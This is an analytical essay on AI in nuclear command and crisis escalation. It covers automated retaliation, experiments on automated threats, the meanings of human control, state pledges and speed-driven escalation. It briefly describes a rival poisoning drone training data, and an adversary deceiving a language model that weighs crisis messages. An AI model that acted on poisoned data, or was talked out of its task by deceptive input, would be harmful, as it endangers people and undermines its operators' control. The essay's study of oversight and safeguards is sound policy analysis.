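According to a 2009 Wired article by Nicholas Thompson, excerpted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), the Soviet system lay mostly dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected any, it checked whether its communication links to the leadership still worked. If the links were down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

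The last step was therefore a human decision, though accounts differ on how many people would have made it. Thompson pictures a single soldier, trained to follow checklists and surrounded by evidence that the enemy had just destroyed the country. An obituary of Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer who had visited the bunkers, mentions a handful of duty officers (West Hawaii Today, 2012). Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done alone in the bunker. "I cannot say if I would push the button," he answered.

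The missile specialist Viktor Surikov said in a 1993 interview, published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), that he and his staff had designed a version of the system in which sensors, rather than a person, would launch the command missiles. These missiles relay launch orders to other forces. His institute's director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, evidently while he was chief of the general staff, rejected it on another general's advice, and nobody built the automatic trigger. This account comes from an interviewer's notes of one man's recollections, but it fits the descriptions of a system that leaves the last step to people.

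The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it was not a tool of brinkmanship either. Yarynich thought the secrecy was "utter stupidity", since a system for retaliation can deter only an adversary who knows about it. But Perimeter may also have been meant to restrain the Soviet side, according to a report by Thompson that WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes. A Soviet leader who was sure the country could retaliate even after the leadership was dead would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. That would have helped in the autumn of 1983, when Petrov had minutes to judge an alarm.

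### Three experiments on a threat from Russia

Schwartz and Horowitz study a more aggressive use of automation, in which a state invades a neighbour and uses a machine to frighten off the neighbour's allies. Like Schelling, they start from the idea that leaders can gain by losing control, and they quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's remark that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

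In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain must defend as a fellow NATO member. President Vladimir Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

In Study 1, 800 British citizens read one of two versions in September 2023. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, AI would make it instead, launching a weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the NATO attack. Participants learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

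Automation raised the average perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line by 12.3 percentage points. The share of people strongly opposed to crossing it rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent supported crossing the line, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to backfire by making people see Russia as more threatening and want higher military spending, but it had no significant effect on either. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat alarms people so much that automating it can add little.

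Automation also added more than 13 points to the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO did not cross the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear might help the side making the threat by giving the target another reason to back down. The example of the islet suggests otherwise, because if crossing the line and staying behind it both became about 13 points more dangerous, staying behind it became no more attractive by comparison. Participants may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave way, or they may have found the automated threat more frightening without comparing the two risks.

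In February 2024, about 1,060 citizens in Study 2 read a milder wording. It left out the statement that a computer or Putin would make the final decision, since a real system might well let someone override it. People still found the automated threat more credible, but they were not significantly less willing to cross the line.

The 117 British members of parliament in Study 3, run in October 2024, read both versions in a random order, with the milder wording. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. But they did not find the automated threat significantly more credible, and put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases.

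| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 citizens | Study 2: about 1,060 citizens | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

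According to the theory, a threat that a machine may carry out is more believable, which makes people more willing to back down. Only Study 1 found both effects. In Study 2, people believed the threat more but were not clearly more willing to back down. In Study 3, the MPs were more willing to back down but did not believe the threat more. Nine per cent of 117 MPs is only ten or eleven people, so the MPs' result also needs repeating with a larger group.

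Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, and chosen the safer course because the worst outcome was so bad. Or they may have thought backing down from an unprecedented machine would be easier to explain to voters than backing down from an ordinary threat. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) similarly argues that stepping back may damage a leader's reputation less when the danger comes from something outside both sides' control, because the crisis is then less of a test of wills. If so, automation could help a threat succeed without making it more credible.

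Explicitly threatening to use nuclear weapons affected the MPs' estimates more than automating the threat did. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent after either explicit threat, automated or not, and at about 34 per cent after a warning that did not mention nuclear weapons.

These percentages are also hard to take literally. Anyone who believed there was a 39 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, and still wanted to cross the line, would have to think that abandoning Estonia was at least 39 per cent as bad as the strike. Some MPs may think so, but others probably gave a figure to express how worried they were. The differences between versions are therefore more informative than the percentages, but even those differences do not show what a cabinet would do.

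### Whether the machine is really on

Participants in the experiments learned from intelligence agencies that the Russian system was running, but a real government would seldom be so sure. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), calls verification extremely challenging because a state would not share its source code for fear of revealing a weakness. Schelling had noticed that with other weapons, too, the evidence that proves a threat may help the enemy defeat it. If automation makes threats more effective, a state also has a reason to claim falsely that it has automated its weapons.

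Schwartz and Horowitz are right that a rival need not fully believe the claim that a machine is on, but how much belief is enough depends on how likely the machine is to strike. Suppose Astria's machine has an 8 per cent chance of striking if it is on, and the president has a 2 per cent chance of ordering a strike if it is off. If Belmar thinks the machine is equally likely to be on or off, the overall chance of a strike is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 per cent, exactly the point at which Belmar is indifferent. Belmar therefore gives way only if it thinks the machine is more likely to be on than off. If the machine were certain to strike, Belmar would give way even if it thought there was only a 4 per cent chance that the machine was on, because the overall chance of a strike would be about 6 per cent.

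Belmar would learn little by testing the claim. Suppose it began by thinking there was an even chance that the 8 per cent machine was on. If it then landed and survived, it should lower that chance only to about 48 per cent. Schelling makes the same point about Russian roulette, where surviving one turn is no reason to think the game is safe.

Schwartz and Horowitz list other ways to make the claim believable. A leader can announce it publicly and risk being caught in a lie, or demonstrate the system in a test, and a rival's spies may find confirmation. But a successful test in March would prove only that the machine existed, not that it was on in June. Astria would do best to convince Belmar that the machine was on and then secretly switch it off, which would keep the pressure on Belmar without risking an accident. Belmar can work this out too. As long as a switch exists, the threat still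 depends on what the president wants, which is the problem automation was supposed to solve.

### Whether a leader would give up control

Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that leaders are often reluctant to give up personal control over crucial decisions. Akhromeev's decision fits this pattern, although it concerned retaliation after a nuclear attack, which is a much stronger reason to automate than holding on to a conquered neighbour. Several other nuclear powers have pledged to keep humans in control. Russia has not, but that does not mean it intends to automate.

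Some leaders would be more tempted than others to have a machine carry out a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz mention those who fear that a first strike would kill them before they could respond, those who are losing a war and need a gamble to save themselves, and autocrats who do not trust their armed forces. An autocrat who worried that officers would refuse to launch could use a machine instead, but would then have to trust the engineers who programmed it and the technicians who maintained it. Any of them could disable it or be bribed to give a rival access.

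A machine may also add least credibility to the threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on a capital, although the case for building one is strongest there. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand to deter a nuclear attack on Washington. But a rival already has good reason to expect people to retaliate. Johnson cites research on revenge by Rose McDermott and colleagues, which suggests that leaders would readily strike back even if they had nothing to gain. Few people would expect the same fury over an attack on NATO aircraft defending Estonia, so a machine could make a bigger difference to that threat. But the invader would then be risking its own destruction for territory it could survive without.

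Smaller threats are easier to delegate to a machine. Just Security points out that states could threaten an automated military response if anyone entered their airspace or contested waters. Astria's president might be much more willing to accept a coastal gun that fires automatically at intruders than a missile that does. But a rival would probably have believed that a person would fire the gun, so automating it would add less credibility to the threat while still adding the risk of a mistake.

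Brinkmanship resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it and can still steer. If Belmar had already automated its own retaliation when Astria switched on its machine, neither leader could back down, even though automating would have made sense for either country if the other had not done the same.

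### Whether a machine can read a signal to stop

A threat of this kind also needs a way to end. Schelling describes a driver who, when a hitchhiker pulls a gun, presses the accelerator to the floor and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Both are in danger as soon as the car speeds up, so the risk has to be small enough for them to survive until the hitchhiker understands and obeys. The driver then has to notice that the gun is gone and brake.

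Astria's machine would have to do the same. Suppose a Belmari landing craft with a jammed rudder runs aground on the islet, and its crew radio that they will leave when the tide rises. A program that checks only whether Belmari troops are ashore would treat this as an invasion. If a nearby Belmari ship then fired a warning shot to keep Astrian vessels away from the stranded crew, the program might count that as an attack. The underwater drones in Deeks's scenario set off a war partly through a mistake like this.

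Johnson expects such failures to become more common. In a crisis, a leader often needs to make clear that the country will not give way but will hold its fire for now. Johnson thinks machine speed would leave too little time for subtle signals like this, even when one side had good information about what the other intended. Johnson admits that the argument is mostly deductive, because there have been so few nuclear crises to study.

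A language model could probably understand the crew's radio message. But if Astria let the model weigh such messages, Belmar could try to persuade or deceive it, for example by promising to withdraw while landing more troops. The machine would then be less of a commitment, because Belmar would once again have a chance to talk its opponent out of carrying out the threat. A simple rule binds the president more tightly because no explanation, even a true one, changes what the machine does.

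A machine's threat is informative only if the machine would not make it in every crisis. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, from King's College London, reports that 76 per cent of Payne's games reached strategic nuclear threats. A government that received such a threat from a rival's model would learn little about whether this crisis was different from any other.

Just Security concludes that as people intervene less in military decisions, they will probably need to talk more through diplomatic channels. When Astria's president sent the destroyers, the president could explain by telephone what they were for. With an automated threat, the president would also have to explain exactly what the machine would treat as a landing. Belmar would then be less likely to trigger the machine by accident, but it would also know how close to the islet it could safely go.

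## What it means for a human to remain in control

Most nuclear-armed governments have responded to the idea of automated launch by promising that humans will stay in control. That could mean any of three powers. The first is formal authority, which people have if an act cannot go ahead without their decision. The second is the ability to question what they are told, which requires time, knowledge and an independent source that would let them find a mistake. The third is the ability to halt an action after it has begun. Someone may have one of these powers without the others. For example, a night watchman who can cut a factory's electricity can stop the machines but has no say in what they make.

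The usual phrase, "human in the loop", refers mainly to authority. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the US Department of Defense has applied it since 2012 to weapons that need an operator to select and authorize specific targets. A human "on the loop" supervises a weapon and can intervene, but the weapon can attack without that person's approval. The difference matters most when a radio link fails, because a weapon with a human on the loop can still attack, while one with a human in the loop cannot.

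### A president, an officer and a coastal battery

Suppose software drafts the options for Astria's president after the collision in the strait. The president still has full authority, since no ship sails until the president chooses, but is less able to question the list. An aide who has read only the software's output cannot explain why the list leaves out waiting a day, so somebody in the room needs to have seen the radar track and feel free to disagree. The president can stop some options after ordering them, such as sending destroyers to the strait, but not a ballistic missile launch. This is a reason to prefer an option that Astria can reverse when the evidence is poor.

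Suppose an Astrian officer has four hours to approve a list of 300 targets that software compiled. Nobody may strike a target without the officer's signature, and the officer counts as in the loop because the list names each target. But the officer has only 48 seconds per target on average, which is enough time to check that an entry is complete but not to request a new photograph.

The officer could instead spend ten minutes on each of 24 targets picked at random. If nine of the 300 are wrong, the sample has about a 53 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Finding one would be a good reason to send back the whole list, if the officer's superiors would accept the delay. Otherwise the officer would sign a list with nine mistakes. The officer could still cancel later strikes, but would have little reason to unless somebody reported what the early ones had hit.

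In the third case, the president authorizes a coastal battery in June to shoot down anything that approaches fast and low without identifying itself. In September, the battery detects such an object. The president exercised authority by setting the rule in June, and nobody decides whether to fire on this particular object. Officials could have questioned the rule in June, for example by asking what the battery would do about an airliner with a broken transponder.

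An operator who can stop a coastal battery from firing automatically may not have time to decide whether to do so. An object 15 kilometres away and approaching at 300 metres per second arrives in 50 seconds. If the battery has to fire at least 20 seconds before the object arrives, the operator has 30 seconds to decide. An operator who needs 10 seconds to notice the alarm and 25 to check it will finish five seconds too late. Pressing the stop button at every alarm would prevent mistaken firings but leave the coast undefended.

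More human control is not always safer. Lauren Kahn gives the example of carrier take-offs, where the Navy's flight manual instructs pilots to "remain out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely. Kahn notes that US policy on military AI calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve every act. That standard suits a well-tested system doing a familiar job, but the appropriate level is much harder to determine for a battery that has never faced a real attack.

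### What governments have promised

The main commitments on AI and nuclear weapons use similar language but cover different steps.

| Commitment | Central wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear guidance, 2024 | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Executive policy, which a president can change |
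| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | The use of AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use | Part of a statute, but worded as a statement of policy |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement, not a treaty |
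| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Non-binding; 61 states supported it |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Demands "human control and oversight" of the systems that states use to command their nuclear weapons and communicate with them | Non-binding; 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions |

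The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself. A president who ordered a strike because of a false AI warning would not have broken it. Section 1638 mainly concerns what happens after the president decides, when people have to carry out the order. Their involvement gives them a chance to notice a mistake or refuse, but Section 1638 does not cover the advice that led to the order.

The 2024 guidance goes further because it includes "informing" the president, so a person should also be involved when the military assembles a warning. It doesn't specify what that person must do, so an analyst who forwarded the software's output unread might satisfy it. In May 2026, the Trump administration told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that it would keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". The Arms Control Association treats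 this as a reaffirmation. The 2026 statement omits the words "all actions critical to", which may just be abbreviation, but a lawyer could read it as a narrower promise.

The Blueprint for Action came out of an international summit on military AI in Seoul. Its sentence on nuclear weapons closely follows a pledge the United States, Britain and France made jointly in 2022. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, points out that a separate US-led declaration on military AI had similar language in its first draft in 2023 but not in the published version.

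India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would stay under human control, and Pakistan has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse that principle. The Arms Control Association's list of such statements covers seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea. But states have not defined which actions must remain under human oversight, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025).

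### The General Assembly vote

Resolution 80/23 was the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine states that voted against: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. No nuclear-weapon state voted in favour, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026).

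The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note of the Biden–Xi statement and the French and British pledge. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, even though it referred to their own commitments.

Their votes are weak evidence that they want to automate nuclear launch. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines that put human control into practice, and reaffirmed that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only full guarantee against their use. A government could accept human control but object to either of those points. Klare quotes an American explanation that cites fear of "a global governance regime", but it concerned a broader resolution on military AI, which the United States also opposed.

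The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026. On 4 December 2026, at a meeting the nuclear powers did not attend, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for the weapons to stay under human control, as reported in Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

### Whether Russia has made a pledge

The Japan Times (2024) reported that in May 2024 a US State Department official urged Russia and China to match the American, British and French declarations. That November, China joined the United States in a statement. The Arms Control Association now counts Russia among the states that have made commitments, though other writers say it has made none.

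In a submission to the United Nations under a resolution of December 2024, Russia calls human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" but makes no specific promise about nuclear weapons. The submission leaves the form of control to each state and allows "means other than direct control", including limits on targets and more reliable equipment. It also says that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene, so one machine might have the job of stopping another. Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" as having no general basis in law.

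Russia went further in its report to the NPT conference in May 2026. It said that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" where nuclear weapons are concerned, with strict oversight by the country's top leaders, and called this approach "an immutable constant". Before then, Russia had made no nuclear pledge comparable to the American one. The new statement is political, and it describes current practice without explicitly ruling out a launch by machine. Even the Soviet Dead Hand system, which left the last step to duty officers, could arguably have met that description.

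### Leaders who cannot check their advice

Erskine and Miller accept that governments have largely rejected fully automated nuclear launch, but doubt that a human in the loop is enough. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller fear that a leader with this authority could end up only endorsing computer outputs that the leader can neither understand nor effectively audit. Automation bias would make this more likely. They also quote the researchers Leins and Kaspersen, who claim that no single human can understand and oversee complex AI systems.

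That claim sets a higher standard than leaders need to meet. A president need not know how an infrared satellite works to use its warnings, but does need to know how often they have been wrong and whether radar confirms what the satellite detected. AI could provide some of these checks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Such checks could have helped Petrov in 1983, when sunlight apparently caused his satellites to report a false launch.

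The objection is much stronger when the software assesses intentions. No second sensor can confirm that Belmar meant to ram the frigate. Agahi thinks AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context to decide whether one is a genuine threat. A president who receives a confident assessment of a rival's motives may have nothing to compare it with except other people's opinions.

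Erskine and Miller also doubt that there will be a single loop. The US intelligence community has 18 organizations that often treat one another as rivals. Each may build its own AI systems, so a leader in a nuclear crisis could receive conflicting assessments. If officials merged them into one recommendation, it might contain only the few points the assessments had in common.

When two systems disagree, a leader can at least see that the answer is uncertain. Agreement can be more misleading. Suppose Astria's navy and its intelligence service use different programs, and each program, starting from even odds, estimates a 70 per cent chance that a ramming was deliberate. If the navy's program used the radar track and the intelligence service's used separate radio intercepts, the two results reinforce each other. Multiplying the odds of 7 to 3 from each gives 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent, which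 is above the 75 per cent the president needed before seizing a Belmari ship. If both programs used the same radar track, the second result adds no information, the chance is still 70 per cent, and the president should hold back. The president sees the same two figures in either case, and so has to ask where each one came from.

Rival agencies gave leaders conflicting advice long before AI, and a leader could make the agencies' analysts argue it out. That would be less useful if the analysts were defending AI outputs they couldn't explain.

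### Turning the promise into procedures

According to Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, including interpreting large streams of data. Kimball calls a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), an article in the association's journal Arms Control Today, argues that security agreements between states must turn this broad principle into operational safeguards.

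Kimball proposes several safeguards. Command systems would have built-in "tripwires" that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority, so a fault in one could not set off the other. Militaries would not let AI choose targets for nuclear war plans, or pick new ones after a nuclear war had begun. Governments would also regularly report how they use AI in nuclear command to a standing group of experts.

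The physical gap is the simplest of these to explain and probably the most reliable, because it does not depend on how well anyone understands the software. It protects a leader's formal authority but does not help if the warning has misled that leader. The ban on choosing targets would partly address that problem by keeping software from drawing up the nuclear options a leader chooses from. Other states would struggle to verify the ban, since a target list looks the same whether a person or software drew it up. Regular reports would help only if governments were candid about systems they normally keep secret.

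Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This has less to do with AI, but it could do more than any software change to help a leader question a warning. A leader who does not have to respond to an attack within minutes can wait for radar data or a second analyst's assessment.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, recommends fail-safe reviews, which a government can begin alone. These are independent, periodic examinations of a country's nuclear systems, meant to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons as unlikely as possible. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment is central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. The organization thinks AI may have undermined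 all three assumptions. It adds that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

Such a review could test each of the three meanings of control. Inspectors could trace every route to a launch and check whether any bypasses a person. In an exercise, they could plant a false record and see whether anyone caught it before it reached the commander. They could also order a halt midway through and time how long the order took to reach the last unit. The planted record would probably reveal the most, because a diagram of the command system cannot show whether people question the information the system gives them.

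Reviews also have limits. A rival learns little from a review if the results stay secret, and AI suppliers may update a model the month after inspectors approve it. Kimball reports that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each would put human control into practice.

### What formal authority still prevents

Formal authority is valuable even if leaders defer to machines too often. Despite their objections, Erskine and Miller accept that it rules out the long-feared case of a machine launching nuclear weapons by itself.

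Suppose warning software reports a convincing but false attack once every ten years. If the software could launch by itself, it would start a nuclear war about once a decade. If a leader had to approve the launch and believed half of the false alarms, there would be one war every 20 years on average. If independent radar and better training meant that the leader believed only one in 20, there would be one every 200 years. In this example, the authority to refuse a launch halves the risk by itself, and a better ability to question warnings reduces it by another factor of ten. But a leader without that authority could not use that ability to prevent a launch.

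Requiring a human to authorize a launch also means that nothing is launched if the software crashes or communications fail. A published pledge to keep this requirement may help inside a government too, because an official who proposed automating the launch would have to argue openly for breaking the pledge.

Giving a human formal authority does not protect against that person's poor judgment. A reckless leader with excellent software and full authority would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement. Erskine and Miller remark that it matters which humans are in the loop, and Kimball mentions the danger of irrational behaviour by the few people who can order a nuclear strike.

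The pledges also cover only nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller find that negotiators have rarely discussed limits on AI in decisions to go to war, partly because software that advises a cabinet does not look like a weapon. Talks on autonomous weapons come closer to the case of the coastal battery. They ended in November 2026 with a weakened agreement that left open whether future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If software recommended a conventional strike on the Belmari base and the battery then shot down whatever was fired in response, Astria would not have broken any of the nuclear pledges.

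## How speed and information affect the risk of war

AI could alter the risk of war even if people keep every final decision. It could change how long leaders have to think, what they believe about who would win, and whether they fear losing their nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Each change could make war more or less likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) concludes that armed forces have only begun to bring AI into nuclear systems, so nobody can yet measure its effect there. Most claims that AI will raise or lower the risk are therefore inferred from how people and states behaved before AI.

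### Time gained and time lost

If a Belmari missile takes 12 minutes to reach the Astrian capital, and Astria's officers need seven minutes to detect it, check the warning and contact the president, the president has five minutes left to decide. Software that cut the seven minutes to three would leave nine. Horowitz argues that AI in early warning could speed up detection and give leaders time for slow, deliberate reasoning, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2, instead of the snap judgments of System 1.

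The gain disappears if Belmar builds a missile that arrives in eight minutes. Armed forces also want AI largely so that they can act before an opponent responds. Horowitz writes that this speed could lead a government that expected to lose a conventional war within hours to fear that its leaders would be killed before they could make any decision about nuclear weapons. It could then plan to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead landed, or authorize junior commanders in advance to fire. Either policy leaves fewer chances to discover a mistake. Horowitz adds that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, so faster warfare need not upset them. But an attack on conventional forces could still threaten nuclear forces if both depend on the same command systems.

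Speed can also reward whoever attacks first, so faster AI is dangerous mainly when it helps attackers more than defenders. In the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, Astria would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if Belmar did, and no division of the strait could keep the peace. With the same costs of war, a peaceful division exists only if the gap between Astria's two chances of winning is no more than 0.25. AI that helped attackers destroy airfields before defenders could react would widen the gap, while AI that helped defenders shoot down the first wave would narrow it. If Astria's chances were 0.65 when attacking first and 0.55 when attacked, both sides would prefer any division that gave Astria between 0.55 and 0.70 of the strait to attacking.

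Fast software can also be wrong. Horowitz points out that designers would have to train warning systems on simulated nuclear attacks because there have been almost no real ones. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a central problem. A program trained on data from Belmar's bases in an ordinary week could misread them in a crisis, when Belmar moves trucks at night and silences its radios because it is afraid.

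The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo in the spring of 2026 is better evidence than any of these arguments because it is a real case. In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) relays that an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report that looked like any other. Officials called off the boarding after they checked the underlying intelligence and found the error.

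AI helped create that danger, and people stopped it by checking the source. It probably helped that a cargo ship is slow, since a missile warning would have left much less time to check. CNN also found that American military and intelligence organizations had no common standard for verifying AI output.

### When automated systems meet

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study that predates today's language models, used a wargame to explore a confrontation in which machines made more of the decisions. The study found that the speed of those decisions could cause inadvertent escalation, and so could differences in how machines and people understand a situation. Deterrence had mostly involved humans trying to understand other humans. With machines making decisions, people would also have to interpret machines, and machines would have to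 interpret people and one another.

A wargame involving future machines can reveal a route to escalation that planners had overlooked. It cannot establish how often states would take that route, because the players and designers have to imagine how the machines will behave.

Ashley Deeks, the legal scholar whose drone scenario Erskine and Miller cite, has described three such routes in more detail. Each begins when a state sends out armed underwater drones to defend itself.

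- **A flawed system.** Two foreign warships pass lawfully through the state's waters. The drones malfunction, take the passage for the start of an attack and sink both ships.
- **A poisoned system.** A rival has tampered with the data used to train the drones. They mistake a neighbouring country's cruise ship, with 1,000 passengers, for a naval vessel about to attack. They fire on the ship and on a naval operations centre in that country.
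- **Competing systems.** The drones approach another state's drones and use sonar to study them. The other drones jam the sonar, as their designers intended. The first group treats jamming as hostile and fires warning shots. The second group treats any shot in its direction as an attack and sinks the first.

More testing might have caught the malfunction, and better security might have stopped the tampering. The interaction between the competing drones is harder to guard against because neither fleet malfunctioned. Each state had tested its drones in what it thought were realistic conditions, but neither had the other's drones to test against. Deeks suggests testing such a system against one built at home or by an ally, which would help only if the substitute behaved like the rival's.

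The scenarios also differ in how much they leave for people to decide. The clash between drones kills nobody, so the two governments could treat it as an expensive accident. The sinking of two crewed warships would put their government under heavy pressure to retaliate, perhaps more because a machine had fired. Deeks wrote the scenarios to work out what international law requires of states, and does not estimate how likely each one is.

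Some writers call the result a "flash war", and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists it among the feared risks. The name comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales and a leading index of American shares was briefly down about 9 per cent. It recovered most of the loss within the hour. A five-second halt in trading one important futures contract helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

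The crash is evidence that programs can together do something none of their owners wanted, but it understates some of the dangers of war and overstates others. An exchange can pause trading and cancel trades, but no similar authority can order two navies to pause, and nobody can undo a sinking. If Astria stopped its drones for five minutes, Belmar's might use the time to destroy them. War is also slower than trading. A trading program can sell thousands of times in a minute, whereas a drone carries only a few missiles and a destroyer needs hours to cross a strait. Governments would therefore usually have time after the first exchange of fire to decide whether to fire again.

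A state can still build pauses into its own forces, such as the tripwires that Kimball wants in nuclear command systems. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, in which rivals would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Deeks's two fleets might not have fought if each government had known that the other's drones jammed sonar or treated jamming as hostile. But governments would have to reveal something about how their weapons behave, which an enemy could exploit.

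### Better estimates and the bargaining range

AI might also prevent wars by helping rivals agree on who would win. The table sets the earlier pair of rival estimates, which left no possible deal, beside a pair that better data might produce. The costs of war are the same as before:

| | Astria's estimate of its chance of winning | Belmar's estimate of Astria's chance | Least Astria would accept | Most Belmar would concede |
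|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival estimates | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Estimates from better data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

With better data, any Astrian share from 0.52 to 0.73 would suit both sides better than war. A deal remains possible as long as Astria's estimate is no more than 0.25 above Belmar's.

Software that counts tanks in satellite images or follows an army's exercises could bring the two sides' estimates of military strength closer together. Russian leaders in 1904 might have been less sure of beating Japan if they could have watched its reformed army in training. But each side has reasons to hide the truth from the other.

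Secrecy is one obstacle to agreement. Suppose Astria has secretly learned to find Belmar's submarines, which raises its chance of winning a war to 0.80. Belmar doesn't know this, so it puts Astria's chance at 0.50 and will concede at most a 0.65 share of what is in dispute. Astria wants at least 0.70. Astria could close the gap by revealing its new ability, but Belmar would then change how it operates its submarines, and Astria might lose the advantage. Even if Belmar's software analysed everything Belmar has collected, it might not find the secret.

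Belmar can also feed Astria's software false evidence, for example by parking dummy launchers where satellites will see them. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, James Johnson warns that a third party could also inflame a crisis between two rivals by spreading false reports of a missile launch or a nuclear detonation. He cites a real case from 2019, when disinformation spread on social media after a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India retaliated against Pakistan. The attack itself would have created strong pressure to retaliate, so it is hard to tell how much the disinformation added.

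The effect of errors that two systems share depends on which side the errors favour. If both sides' models overrate Astria's navy by the same amount, the estimates still agree and a deal is still possible, although it favours Astria more than it should. A shared tendency to overrate one's own side is much worse. Suppose Astria's true chance of winning is 0.60 and each model overrates its owner's chances by 0.15, perhaps because both learned from optimistic military reports. Astria then estimates its chance at 0.75, while Belmar estimates Astria's chance at 0.45. The gap of 0.30 is too wide for a deal, even if the two governments bought the same software.

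AI could ease the problem of secrecy if it let states prove some facts without exposing others. Johnson thinks it might reduce the need for inspectors to enter sensitive sites to verify arms control agreements. But even if states agreed about who would win a war, they could still disagree about how much each was willing to suffer, so leaders would still have a reason to bluff about their resolve. The whole argument is deduced from a model of bargaining, and its results hold only if leaders use the estimates as the model assumes.

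### Accurate facts and bad decisions

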